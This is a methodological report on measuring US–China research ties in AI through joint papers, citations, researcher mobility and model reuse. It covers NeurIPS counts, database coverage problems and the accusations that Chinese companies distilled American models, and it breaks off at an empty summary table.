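# Measuring research ties between the United States and China in AI: joint papers, citations and the movement of researchers

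## What publication records and career histories can show

China and the United States publish more scientific research than any other countries. *Discovery* (2026), a report from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), puts China at about 1.08 million articles and conference papers in 2024 and the United States at about 440,000, out of 3.5 million worldwide. The two research systems developed partly together. Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2014), in *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science*, counted 3 papers with authors in both countries in 1978 and 20,371 in 2012. The two governments are now rivals, above all in artificial intelligence, and officials on both sides ask how closely their researchers are still connected. The question is hard to answer because analysts can't observe these ties directly and have to infer them from papers, reference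 lists and CVs.

Research ties between two countries are usually called entanglement, meaning the degree to which their research depends on shared work, on each other's results and on each other's people. Entanglement has no agreed single measure, partly because it covers several things that leave different kinds of evidence. Joint papers, which have at least one author at an institution in each country, can be identified from their lists of authors and institutions. Researchers may also use each other's results without ever meeting, which shows up in reference lists. Moves between the countries to study or work show up in researchers' CVs and in the changing addresses on their papers. One country's research may also depend on the other's, in the sense that it would get worse if the tie broke. No record shows this dependence directly, so an analyst has to work out what would have happened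 without the tie, or find a case where the tie broke and examine the damage.

Joint papers, citations and the movement of researchers can show different levels of connection between two countries. Researchers in two countries could stop writing papers together but still read each other's work closely, and one country could train half of the other's engineers even if its professors seldom published with anyone there.

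### The databases

Almost every study of joint papers starts from a bibliographic database, which lists each paper's title, authors, institutions, date and references. Clarivate's Web of Science is the most selective of the large databases, and its contents are chosen by in-house editors. Elsevier's Scopus covers more, with advice from an international board of researchers. Digital Science aims to include all the scholarly content it can get in its Dimensions database and lets users do the filtering. Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, found 27 million documents from 2008 to 2017 in Scopus, 23 million in the part of Web of Science they could access, and 36 million in Dimensions. Only about 18 million were in both Scopus and Web of Science.

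OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 240 million works, started in 2022 as the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft had discontinued. Many studies of AI now use it because it includes conference papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review), and computer scientists publish much of their work in those two forms.

Counts of Chinese papers depend heavily on the choice of database. Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published roughly 997,300 citable articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in the journals of the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites those figures and finds that OpenAlex covers 37% of a set of 1,987 core Chinese journals and 24% of the set's articles. *Discovery* (National Science Board, 2025), the technical appendix to an official US series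 on science indicators, warns that Scopus undercounts China because it requires an English title and abstract. Since Americans and Chinese mostly write together in English, these databases miss few joint papers, but they miss much of the domestic work an analyst would compare them with.

A gap in coverage that opens and closes is worse than a steady one. In OpenAlex, China's output climbs steeply from 2000, draws level with that of the United States in 2011, falls sharply until 2016 and then climbs again. Okamura (2022), in *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'*, suggested that a recorded drop in the number of Chinese researchers in 2008 and 2009 might explain this pattern. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, have a better explanation. Between 2003 and 2011, about 60–70% of the Chinese papers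 in OpenAlex came from one domestic source, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, and by 2016 that source was adding almost none. The rise and fall disappears when those papers are excluded, and it never appeared in Web of Science or Scopus. From 2016 on, all three databases give nearly the same figures for China's English-language output, so trends measured from 2016 are much more reliable than trends measured from 2005.

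### From an address to a country

Publication databases record the institution an author lists on a paper, not the author's nationality. Software then matches the institution's name to a registry to find its country. Some data is lost at each step. *OpenAlex*, a methodological note from the AI policy observatory of the OECD (OECD.AI), reports that institutions are available for only about 51% of the AI publications in the database, and notes that its collaboration statistics may therefore be too low. Coverage also varies by compiler and venue. In one collection of conference papers, described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), the institution is present for 74% of papers from NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference, but for only 35% of papers from ACL, the main conference on language processing.

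Incomplete records particularly distort counts of joint papers. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex gave the right number of authors for just 40% of the Chinese-language articles they could match to a domestic catalogue, often because it kept only the first author. A paper whose American second author is missing looks purely Chinese. Reference lists are even less complete, and only 7% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex had any references. Counts of how often Chinese researchers cite American work therefore cover, in practice, only what they publish in international venues.

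Counts of US–China papers depend on how analysts interpret authors' addresses. OpenAlex uses separate country codes for mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, so a paper with authors from Hong Kong and Stanford counts as a US–China paper only if the analyst groups Hong Kong with mainland China. The National Science Board notes that authors may hold honorary posts or may have moved since they did the work, so an address may not show where the research took place.

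Counting joint papers requires knowing only where the authors work, but tracking researchers between countries also requires knowing whether the Wei Zhang on a 2016 paper is the Wei Zhang on a 2021 paper. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), OpenAlex tells authors apart using names, coauthors, institutions, topics, citation patterns and, where they exist, personal identifier codes. The results can be poor. In *OpenAlex* (2025), Borrego and Urbano report that their own profiles listed past institutions where they had never worked, eight for one of them and eleven for the other. Chinese names are especially hard to tell apart because spelling them in Latin letters drops the characters and tones that distinguish them. If software merges a Wei Zhang in Beijing with another in Boston, the combined record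 looks like one researcher moving back and forth between China and the United States, and if it splits one person's record at a change of job, it hides a real move.

### Which papers are about AI

Researchers have no standard list of AI papers, and the lists they use vary widely in size. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports a search of Scopus for 203 keywords, including "image processing" and "genetic algorithm", that returned 5.19 million publications since 2000. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, counted the papers of 13 top conferences over almost the same period and found 106,622, about a fiftieth as many.

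*Identifying AI Research*, by Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four ways of finding AI papers among the same 72 million publications. The first searches titles and abstracts for keywords, and the second uses an automatic classification of papers by field. The third uses a language model that the researchers trained on the subject labels of arXiv, the open preprint repository. The fourth groups papers into clusters by citation and keeps the clusters in which most papers look like AI. Of the 5 million papers that at least one method identified as AI, all four identified only about 595,000. The share of papers with an American institution was 13–14% under every method, while the share with a Chinese institution ranged from 35% to 44%.

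That spread is small compared with the difference between the broad literature and papers at the top AI conferences. The same team found an American institution on 45% of top-conference papers since 2010 and a Chinese one on 25%. China dominates the broad literature but trails at the top conferences, and neither result is an error. The broad methods also miss many of the conference papers. Keyword search found half of them, and the field-of-study classification found 44%. OECD.AI selects its AI papers with a closely related classification. Studies of joint work based on NeurIPS therefore cover largely different papers from those based on OpenAlex, and there is no reason to expect their figures to agree.

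### Counting one joint paper

Suppose five people write a paper. Three work at a university in Beijing and one at a university in California. The fifth lists two universities, another in Beijing and one in Boston. How much of the paper should count as Chinese?

Full counting gives each country on the paper one whole credit, however many authors it has. Fractional counting divides a single credit, usually among the authors, so each of the five adds one fifth to the country where they work. The fifth author's share needs a separate rule. A few studies divide the credit among institutions, regardless of the number of authors; *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) does this for papers at three machine-learning conferences.

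| Rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional by author, fifth author split evenly | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fractional by author, fifth author assigned to Beijing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fractional by author, fifth author assigned to Boston | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fractional by institution (four institutions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of these are defensible for different purposes. Full counting suits the question of whether a tie exists, and fractional counting suits the question of how much each country produced, because the credits add up to the number of papers. (Terms vary: Okamura calls the first rule "binary" and uses "full counting" for a rule that gives one credit per author.) The National Science Board uses whole counts for collaboration and fractional counts for output, and warns that the figures are not directly comparable. For example, if this paper were all that China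 published in a year, dividing one joint paper by 0.7 papers of output would give a collaboration rate of 143%.

The fifth author is a harder case. This person holds posts in both countries, so the paper would count as joint even without the Californian. According to the OECD.AI note, such double affiliations can inflate measures of collaboration. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) notes that fractional counting does not settle the matter either, since the credit depends on how the database recorded the two addresses. A fall in joint papers can therefore mean that two groups stopped working together, or only that a professor in Boston gave up a visiting title in Beijing.

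Full counting also treats joint papers the same whether or not they have authors in third countries. Wagner and colleagues found that 65% of the joint papers from 2012 involved only China and the United States, while the rest also had authors in other countries. In a paper with dozens of institutions, the American and Chinese authors may hardly know each other.

### Numbers and shares

The same papers can correctly be used to show that collaboration is growing or that it is shrinking, depending on the measure. For example, China and the United States might each publish 100 papers in one year, including the same 20 joint papers. Some years later, China might publish 300 and the United States 110, including 30 joint papers. The number of joint papers would have risen by half, but their share would have fallen from 20% to 10% of Chinese output and risen from 20% to 27% of American output.

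By NCSES counts, China's output grew from about 379,000 papers in 2014 to 1.08 million in 2024, while American output rose from about 428,000 to 440,000. Joint papers would have had to nearly triple over the decade to keep the same share of Chinese papers, and to grow by about 3% to keep the same share of American papers. Because China's own laboratories are growing fast, one would expect the joint share of Chinese papers to fall even if no American or Chinese scientist stopped working with a partner.

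Okamura tries to get round this with a measure called affinity. It divides the number of joint papers by the number of papers that have an author in at least one of the two countries:

affinity = joint papers / (US papers + Chinese papers − joint papers)

In the invented example, affinity falls from 20/180, or 11%, to 30/380, or 8%. The measure treats the two countries alike and correctly avoids counting worldwide growth in publishing as closer ties, but it still falls when one country's output outgrows the other's. Okamura found that US–China affinity rose for two decades across 15 scientific disciplines and turned down in most of them around 2019. China's total output grew by a quarter between 2019 and 2021, which probably explains some of the downturn. Part of the earlier rise is also doubtful, because hundreds of thousands of purely domestic Chinese papers disappeared from OpenAlex between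 2011 and 2016. Their loss shrinks the denominator and raises affinity even if collaboration hasn't changed. Some analysts avoid totals of this sort and instead estimate how many joint papers chance and country size alone would produce.

### The delay between a collaboration and its record

A joint paper appears in a database only after two groups have met, agreed on a project, done the work, and written, revised and published the paper. According to Okamura, many journal articles take several years just to go from result to publication. AI research is published faster, since NeurIPS takes submissions in spring and meets in December, and preprints appear within days. Even so, a joint paper from 2021 is evidence about a relationship that existed in 2019 or 2020, and possibly about a doctoral student who arrived in 2015. If a government discourages collaboration today, papers already under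 way will keep the count up for a while, and the count will be just as slow to recover if the policy is later reversed.

The databases can also distort trends over time. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, note that OpenAlex generally dates a paper by its first appearance online and Scopus by its formal issue, so the same article can fall in different years. The latest year is nearly always incomplete, and Hung treats the 2025 figures as provisional for this reason. OECD.AI attributes an apparent drop in publications in 2024 mostly to changes in how OpenAlex processed its data. A drop in the latest year therefore deserves little weight until another year of data is available.

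### People and their moves

Papers show where researchers work, but studies of talent usually want to know where they come from. These studies assign people to countries in three ways. Current affiliation is the easiest to get. The country of the undergraduate degree, which talent studies call a researcher's origin, is used as a proxy for nationality on the assumption that most people take a first degree at home. In surname inference, a program using only the name compares the family name, and often the given name, with lists of names common among people of Chinese descent, and returns a label or a probability. The three methods classify the same people quite differently, as four invented cases show.

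| Researcher | By affiliation | By first degree | By surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, first degree in Nanjing, works in Seattle | United States | China | Chinese |
| Chen, born and educated in California, works in Seattle | United States | United States | Chinese |
| Liu, from Shanghai, first degree in Michigan, works in Shanghai | China | United States | Chinese |
| Miller, first degree in Ohio, works in Beijing | China | United States | Not Chinese |

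Of the three, a researcher's first degree is the best guide to nationality, but someone has to look it up for each person, so samples stay small and lean towards famous researchers. Surnames are printed on the papers, so analysts can classify millions of authors without looking anyone up. But the errors are systematic. A surname does not distinguish a Chinese student who arrived last year from an American whose great-grandparents came from China, or either of them from a Singaporean, and a name like Lee may be Chinese, Korean or English. This is a serious defect when counting foreign talent, but surnames may be close to the right measure for studying whether an atmosphere of suspicion affects scientists, since people can be suspected because of their names whatever their nationality.

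Publication records and CVs can both show when researchers move between countries. The OECD (2025) infers the migration of scientists from changes in the affiliations they report, so someone whose papers carry an American address one year and a Chinese one later is counted as having moved. This method covers researchers who publish anywhere in the world, but it misses anyone who stops publishing, as many people do on joining a company, and mistakes in telling authors apart carry over into its results. Public CVs and personal web pages list degrees, dates and jobs, including those that led to no papers, but they exist only for people who post them, and they go out of date.

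A change in a researcher's listed affiliation doesn't always mean that the researcher moved. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, built a measure called knowledge flow. A researcher with posts in both countries in two successive years counts as a flow in each direction. If the researcher lists only the American post in the following year, that counts as a flow from China to the United States. The measure suits their purpose, which is to trace knowledge rather than the movement of people. But a scientist who drops a Chinese post without ever leaving Boston counts as an arrival. There were probably many such cases after 2018, when American investigators began to scrutinize undisclosed Chinese posts.

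### Comparing changes

These measures don't by themselves show what caused a change. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, reduced the output of American scientists who work with colleagues in China. These scientists published, say, 20 papers a year per group before it began and 18 afterwards. The drop could have many causes, so the analyst compares them with similar American scientists who work with colleagues in Europe, whose output rose from 16 papers to 19 over the same years.

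Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among the other scientists from the change among the affected ones. The affected scientists changed by 18 − 20 = −2 papers a year and the others by 19 − 16 = +3, so the estimated effect is −2 − 3 = −5 papers a year. A before-and-after comparison of the affected scientists alone would have given −2. Comparing the two groups only after the event would have given −1, because that does not account for the affected scientists having published 4 more papers a year than the others beforehand.

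The estimate assumes that, without the programme, the scientists with Chinese partners would also have gained 3 papers. Nobody can observe this, so analysts check whether the two groups followed parallel trends in the years before. Parallel trends make the assumption more plausible but do not prove that it held afterwards. The pandemic is an obvious threat to the assumption in this case, because it began in the middle of the programme and closed China's borders for longer than Europe's. The programme may also have affected the comparison group. If scientists with European partners grew cautious as well, the estimate is too small. If projects moved from the affected scientists to the comparison group, the estimate is too large, because each paper that moved counts as both a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

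## Joint American and Chinese papers at NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025

WIRED searched the papers from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference and reported in January 2026 that 141 of 5,290 had authors at institutions in both the United States and China, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The number of joint papers rose by about 5%, but their share of all papers fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) gives WIRED's 2025 share as about 3%, which is the same as the 2024 share at that rounding.

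The fall may well be due to chance. If the share had stayed at its 2024 level, the 2025 conference would have had 158 joint papers, 17 more than it did. Even if every paper in both years had the same chance of being joint, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in three.

A plain count of joint papers doesn't show whether 3% is low, because that depends on how many the two countries' sizes alone would produce. The figure may look low because the two countries dominate the conference. The *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists 12,046 author entries from China, 9,058 from the United States and 1,120 from South Korea, which comes third.

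NeurIPS is also a poor guide to the rest of AI. Li and colleagues found that work between China and the United States made up about 8% of cross-border collaboration at machine-learning conferences from 2020 to 2024, compared with about 12.4% across the five branches of AI they studied and about 15% in research on the web and information retrieval. They suspect that worsening relations between the two governments affected machine learning most, but their data don't show the cause.

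### Counting with a coding agent

WIRED used Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and running code, to scan the papers and identify links between the two countries, according to DevX's *WIRED Analyzes US-China AI Collaboration*. Automation makes it practical to search an entire conference, but it also introduces errors, which matter more here because joint papers are rare.

Even if the program wrongly marks only one in 200 of the more than 5,000 ordinary papers as joint, it adds 26 false joint papers, nearly a fifth of WIRED's total. If it also misses one real joint paper in ten, it loses about 14. Either error is larger than the 7-paper rise between the two years.

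False hits are easier to find than missed papers. Someone can check all 141 hits by hand in a few days and remove the false ones. Finding the missed papers requires reading a sample of the thousands that the program did not flag. With 14 missed papers among them, a sample of 500 would probably contain only one or two.

Many mistakes would come from the names of institutions. Boston and Shenyang each have a Northeastern University, and New York University has a campus in Shanghai. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* describes this problem in the affiliations it collected from conference websites and from OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions. Some affiliations were missing or too vague to use, and mapping software could put a global organisation in the wrong country. The researchers assigned the locations of certain institutions by rule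 and checked others by hand.

The type of error also depends on the tool. A script that looks up institutions in a list repeats the same mistakes, which distort a single year's total but partly cancel out in a comparison between years if the same script processes both. A language model that classifies each paper separately may make different mistakes in each run, and these cancel out less.

### Three totals for one conference

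Sources variously put the size of NeurIPS 2025 at 5,290, 5,526 and 5,823 papers. They are counting different things.

In 2025, NeurIPS reviewed papers in three tracks: a main track, one for datasets and benchmarks, and a new one for position papers, which argue for a view. The main track alone accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference's fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025), gives the same figure right after mentioning the three tracks, so it's easy to mistake it for the total across all three.

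Paper Copilot counts 5,526 papers, of which 5,275 were accepted and 251 rejected. The site's *NeurIPS 2024 Statistics* page explains that it shows rejected papers only if their authors agreed to make them public.

The highest figure, 5,823 accepted papers with 25,677 authors, comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study of where researchers trained and work. That is 533 more papers than the main track accepted, about as many as the other two tracks should have added. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 1,995 submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track and a deliberate effort to match the main track's standards. If that track accepted a quarter of its submissions, it would have added about 500 papers, and position papers could account for the rest.

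| Total | Probable contents | 141 papers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,290 | Accepted papers in the main track | 2.7% |
| 5,526 | Accepted main-track papers and some rejected ones | 2.6% |
| 5,823 | Accepted papers in all three tracks | 2.4% |

The choice of total can change the share by as much as the difference between 2024 and 2025. The middle row is a mistake because its total includes rejected papers. The share is 2.7% if WIRED's program read only the main track and 2.4% if it read all three tracks. Dividing main-track joint papers by the total for all tracks would understate the share, because the other 533 papers would contain some joint papers too, about 14 at the main track's rate.

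The comparison between years has a similar problem, because WIRED's totals cover two tracks in 2024 but only one in 2025. The 4,497 papers for 2024 include 4,037 from the main track and 460 on datasets and benchmarks (NeurIPS, 2024). If joint papers were equally common in both 2024 tracks, about 120 of the 134 were in the main track. In that case, the number of joint papers in the main track rose by about 17% rather than 5%, and their share still fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

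But joint papers may have been more common among the dataset papers, since building a large dataset or benchmark often takes a large team from several institutions. If 26 of the 460 dataset papers (5.7%) were joint, the main track's share was already 2.7% in 2024 and the share did not fall. The joint rate among dataset papers would then be about twice the main track's, which is possible.

### Authors who are hard to place

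Some papers are hard to classify as American or Chinese even for a careful human reader, such as those from Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's large laboratory in Beijing. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of papers from leading AI conferences, treats it as a Chinese corporate laboratory and credits it with more than 500 papers written with universities. Microsoft collaborates especially often with Tsinghua University and Peking University, which are also in Beijing.

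A paper by Microsoft Research Asia and Tsinghua is Chinese if classified by location, since everyone works in Beijing. It is a joint paper if classified by ownership, because an American company pays for half of the work and can use the results. Classifying by location fits the usual definition of a joint paper. But a program that assigns every Microsoft affiliation to the United States will classify by ownership, even if nobody chose that method, and will regularly count Beijing papers as evidence of ties between the two countries.

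Chinese companies with American offices pose the same problem. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has offices in San Jose and Seattle as well as Beijing, according to KrASIA, an Asian business news site. An author who lists only "ByteDance" could work in any of them. Likewise, 550 entries in Paper Copilot's list of affiliations read only "Google".

Whether Hong Kong counts as part of China also matters a good deal at NeurIPS. Paper Copilot almost certainly groups it with the mainland, because it doesn't list Hong Kong among the eight largest countries. The Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 entries, nearly as many as the 455 for all of Australia, which is in eighth place, and Hong Kong has several other big research universities.

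Double affiliations are becoming more common at NeurIPS, and a single author with posts in different countries is enough to make a paper joint. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, used OpenReview to list the affiliations on every paper accepted to the 2025 conference, and observe that many leading authors now combine a university job with a position at a company's AI laboratory. OpenReview profiles can differ from the printed papers, since an author who changes jobs between submission in May and the conference in December may update only one of them.

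A doctoral student from a Chinese university who interns at an American company for a summer might list the university, the company or both on a paper, depending on the company's rules and the supervisor's habits. The tie is real, since the student learns how the company works and its staff learn from the student. But it may last three months and involve no contact between the two institutions afterwards.

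Analysts could address most of these counting problems by publishing two totals, one based on where each laboratory is and one based on who owns it, and by marking papers that are joint only because one author has a second affiliation. A large gap between the totals would mean that multinational companies account for much of the apparent connection between the two countries.

### Reusing each other's models

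WIRED also looked for papers that used the other country's technology. Llama, a family of language models from Meta, appeared in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions. Qwen, a similar family from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American ones. Both have open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained models and run or modify them. The transformer, a neural-network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, appeared in 292 papers with Chinese authors.

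The figures for Llama and Qwen add up to 169, more than the 141 joint papers, though some papers may appear in both groups. Reuse seems to be at least as common as coauthorship, and it requires much less, since a student in Hangzhou can download Llama and build on it without knowing anyone at Meta. In this respect reuse is more like citation than collaboration, but it's a stronger sign of use because a citation may be only a passing mention.

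The three counts measure different things, however. The figure of 292 Chinese papers for the transformer probably reflects how many present it as an important part of their work. It is implausibly low as a count of all those that relied on the transformer, because Llama, Qwen and nearly all other current language models are transformers and the conference had so many papers on language models. The Llama and Qwen counts are closer to actual use, but a paper may build a new method on a model or use it only for comparison. A joint paper that uses Qwen can also add to the American count even if its Chinese coauthors chose the model.

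Using a model also doesn't mean depending on it. If Meta withdrew Llama tomorrow, most Chinese groups could switch to Qwen, though they would lose some time, and American groups using Qwen could switch back to Llama if Qwen were withdrawn. Both countries' research would be very different without the transformer, but neither government can take it away, because the design has been public for years.

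### What conference papers miss

Conference papers leave out unpublished research, and companies do much of the most advanced work in AI. Li and colleagues found that the share of machine-learning conference papers with a company collaborator fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024. They suggest that companies needed academic partners less because they turned to large language models and built their own research teams. If so, NeurIPS papers increasingly reflect university research rather than the field as a whole.

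This could bias the count in either direction. A company that hides its methods from domestic rivals has even more reason to hide them from a laboratory in the other country, so the leading companies may have almost no joint projects. In that case, the published papers overstate how connected the most advanced work is. But KrASIA notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta employ many Chinese researchers, and a count of joint papers misses ties of that kind. The conference's rules can also affect the sample. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that NeurIPS announced in March 2026 that it would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions.

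Most adoption of open-weight models also happens outside research papers. In January 2026, The Deep View reported that Qwen had passed 700 million downloads. Downloads are a crude measure, because automated systems can fetch the same model many times. But even a small fraction of 700 million is far more than the 63 papers at NeurIPS. An American start-up that builds its product on Qwen depends on Chinese research, and a database of papers would not record this.

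Distillation is even harder to observe. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that do it with a rival's model without permission.

American accusations go back at least to 2024. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, reports that in that year Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

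On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the agencies say these companies used billions of tokens (word fragments) across millions of exchanges with American models. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but object to the scale and purpose of its use here.

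Before the agencies' advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes an earlier embassy statement that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

If the agencies are right, distillation is a strong tie in one direction, with Chinese models depending on American ones. The advisory's figures don't show how strong it is. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens of answers would be a small part of the data. They may be an especially valuable part, though, because developers can use them late in training to teach a model how to reason and follow instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in the matter, since they compete with the companies they accuse.

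One test of whether distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy would be whether their new models fall further behind once American companies block it effectively. If the models keep pace, the agencies have overstated the dependence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, Axios reports.

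## Joint AI papers in the large databases since 2000

The large databases show similar trends from 2000 to 2020. AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese institutions were rare in 2000, grew quickly in number after 2010 and reached about 10,000 a year by 2020. Analysts disagree about what happened next, especially about whether joint work peaked in 2019.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science and Public Policy*, cover the longest period. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025 as a network of countries linked by joint papers, and they divide the period into four phases. Until 2009 Western countries led the network, which had a single pole. China became a second pole between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021, when relations between governments were already strained. From 2022 to 2025 the network split between the two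 poles, a change the researchers call "strategic bifurcation".

They also found that China publishes the most papers, while the United States still has more influence over the network's structure, meaning roughly that more of the ties between countries run through it. They think political intervention and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom, and that technical breakthroughs set off rounds of investment that reshape the network again.

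The four phases cover AI research worldwide, so they don't show when joint US–China papers peaked. A network can split into two groups while the number of papers between them is still growing, if the number within each group grows faster. The last phase also includes 2025, for which the records were probably incomplete at the time of the study.

### A fall in 2021 that later data removed

The best-known count of joint papers comes from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), the 2022 edition found 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, five times the number in 2010 but slightly below a peak in 2019. The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* (2022) gave the previous year's total as above 10,000, and Tech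 Monitor, a technology news site, put the fall at 6%.

Michael Sellitto, then deputy director of the Stanford institute, told Tech Monitor that tensions between the governments and the China Initiative had "cast a pall over collaborations" for some researchers. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the Index's steering committee, said it was unclear whether the dip reflected a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change.

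Perrault's first possibility now looks right. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives 10,470 joint papers for 2021, which is 2.1% more than in 2020 and the slowest growth since 2010. The two editions imply almost the same total for 2020: about 10,280 if the first edition's 9,660 was a 6% fall, and about 10,250 if 10,470 was a 2.1% rise. But the total for 2021 went up by 810 papers between the editions, most likely because the first came out in March 2022, before the databases had caught up with 2021. In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI notes that capturing a year's publications can take until the middle of the next year.

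The 2023 edition also changed the method by adding Chinese-language papers, which analysts found with keywords. Its total for 2010 must be higher than the earlier edition's, because the 2021 total rose while the growth since 2010 shrank from fivefold to fourfold. But few Chinese-language papers have American authors, so the added papers probably account for little of the increase in the 2021 total. The fall Sellitto was explaining probably never happened, though he may have been right about the mood among researchers.

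Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supplied the Index's data by merging Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure and two smaller sources. The center's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs a tracker that shows joint AI papers rising by about 3% in 2021. The two results agree, but they share much of their data, so the second adds little confirmation.

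ETO compares its AI figures with a Nikkei Asia report on science as a whole. According to Japanese government analysts cited in that report, joint US–China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, the first drop in 28 years, even though papers by international teams in general rose by 7%. Joint AI papers therefore held up in a year when joint US–China papers overall declined. ETO acknowledges that the figures come from different databases, but the gap of eight percentage points between AI and all fields is probably too large to be explained by coverage alone.

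The publications section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* no longer includes a count of US–China papers. The Index switched to OpenAlex in 2025, and its analysts could not assign a country to 39% of the AI publications from 2024. A count of joint papers from that data would therefore be far too low.

### The turning point in critical technologies

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, dates the peak in joint US-Chinese research to 2019 across 74 "critical technologies", including AI, nanomaterials and quantum technology. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), an article on ASPI's site The Strategist, draws on more than 7 million Web of Science papers from 2005 to 2024. Joint work grew for most of that period and fell after 2019, though the United States is still China's largest research partner.

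ASPI gives a joint paper less weight the more authors it has from other countries, so a paper by one American and one Chinese researcher counts for more than the same paper with three Germans added. This is a sensible way to measure direct contact, but the total can fall even if the number of joint papers doesn't, because teams may add partners from other countries. The AI Index gives every joint paper the same weight.

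ASPI also calculates a collaboration intensity, which adjusts for the growth of both countries:

intensity = weighted joint papers / √(US output × Chinese output)

By this measure the decline after 2019 is steeper, and The Strategist describes US–China collaboration as drifting back towards its 2005 level.

### Why the counts disagree

The counts start from very different sets of AI papers. The AI Index found about 496,000 AI publications worldwide for 2021 in its merged databases, and its newest edition found about 258,000 for 2024 in OpenAlex. *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields* (Boothby and Schneider, 2024), a short report from the US government's science statistics agency, found 123,402 for 2022 in Scopus. Daniel Hook, the chief executive of Digital Science, found the fewest, about 60,000 for 2024 in the company's Dimensions database, according to Times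 Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*.

These differences limit how many joint papers each set can contain. In Boothby and Schneider's set, 12,642 papers from 2022 had an American author, and 39% of those, about 4,900, also had a foreign coauthor of any nationality. Even if all 4,900 had a Chinese coauthor, that would be less than half of the 10,470 joint papers that the AI Index found for 2021.

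The trend in international work also depends on how it is measured. Li and colleagues found that the share of papers at the top conferences with authors in more than one country rose in most branches of AI, reaching 40% in computer vision and 38% in research on the web and information retrieval in 2020–2024. But when they counted every pair of coauthors on each paper, the share of pairs in different countries peaked in 2010–2014 in most branches and then declined.

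Larger teams alone can lower the share of author pairs that cross a border. On a paper by two people in Beijing and one in Boston, two of the three pairs cross a border. If three more colleagues in Beijing join, only five of the fifteen pairs do, although the paper still counts as one joint paper and the Boston author is just as involved. At general AI conferences, the average paper had 2.5 authors in the early 2000s and 4.5 in the early 2020s. Li and colleagues attribute the decline in cross-border pairs mainly to reduced exchange between China and the United States. Reduced exchange may explain part of the decline, but the decline began while most counts of US–China papers were still rising.

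| Source | Database and last year | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
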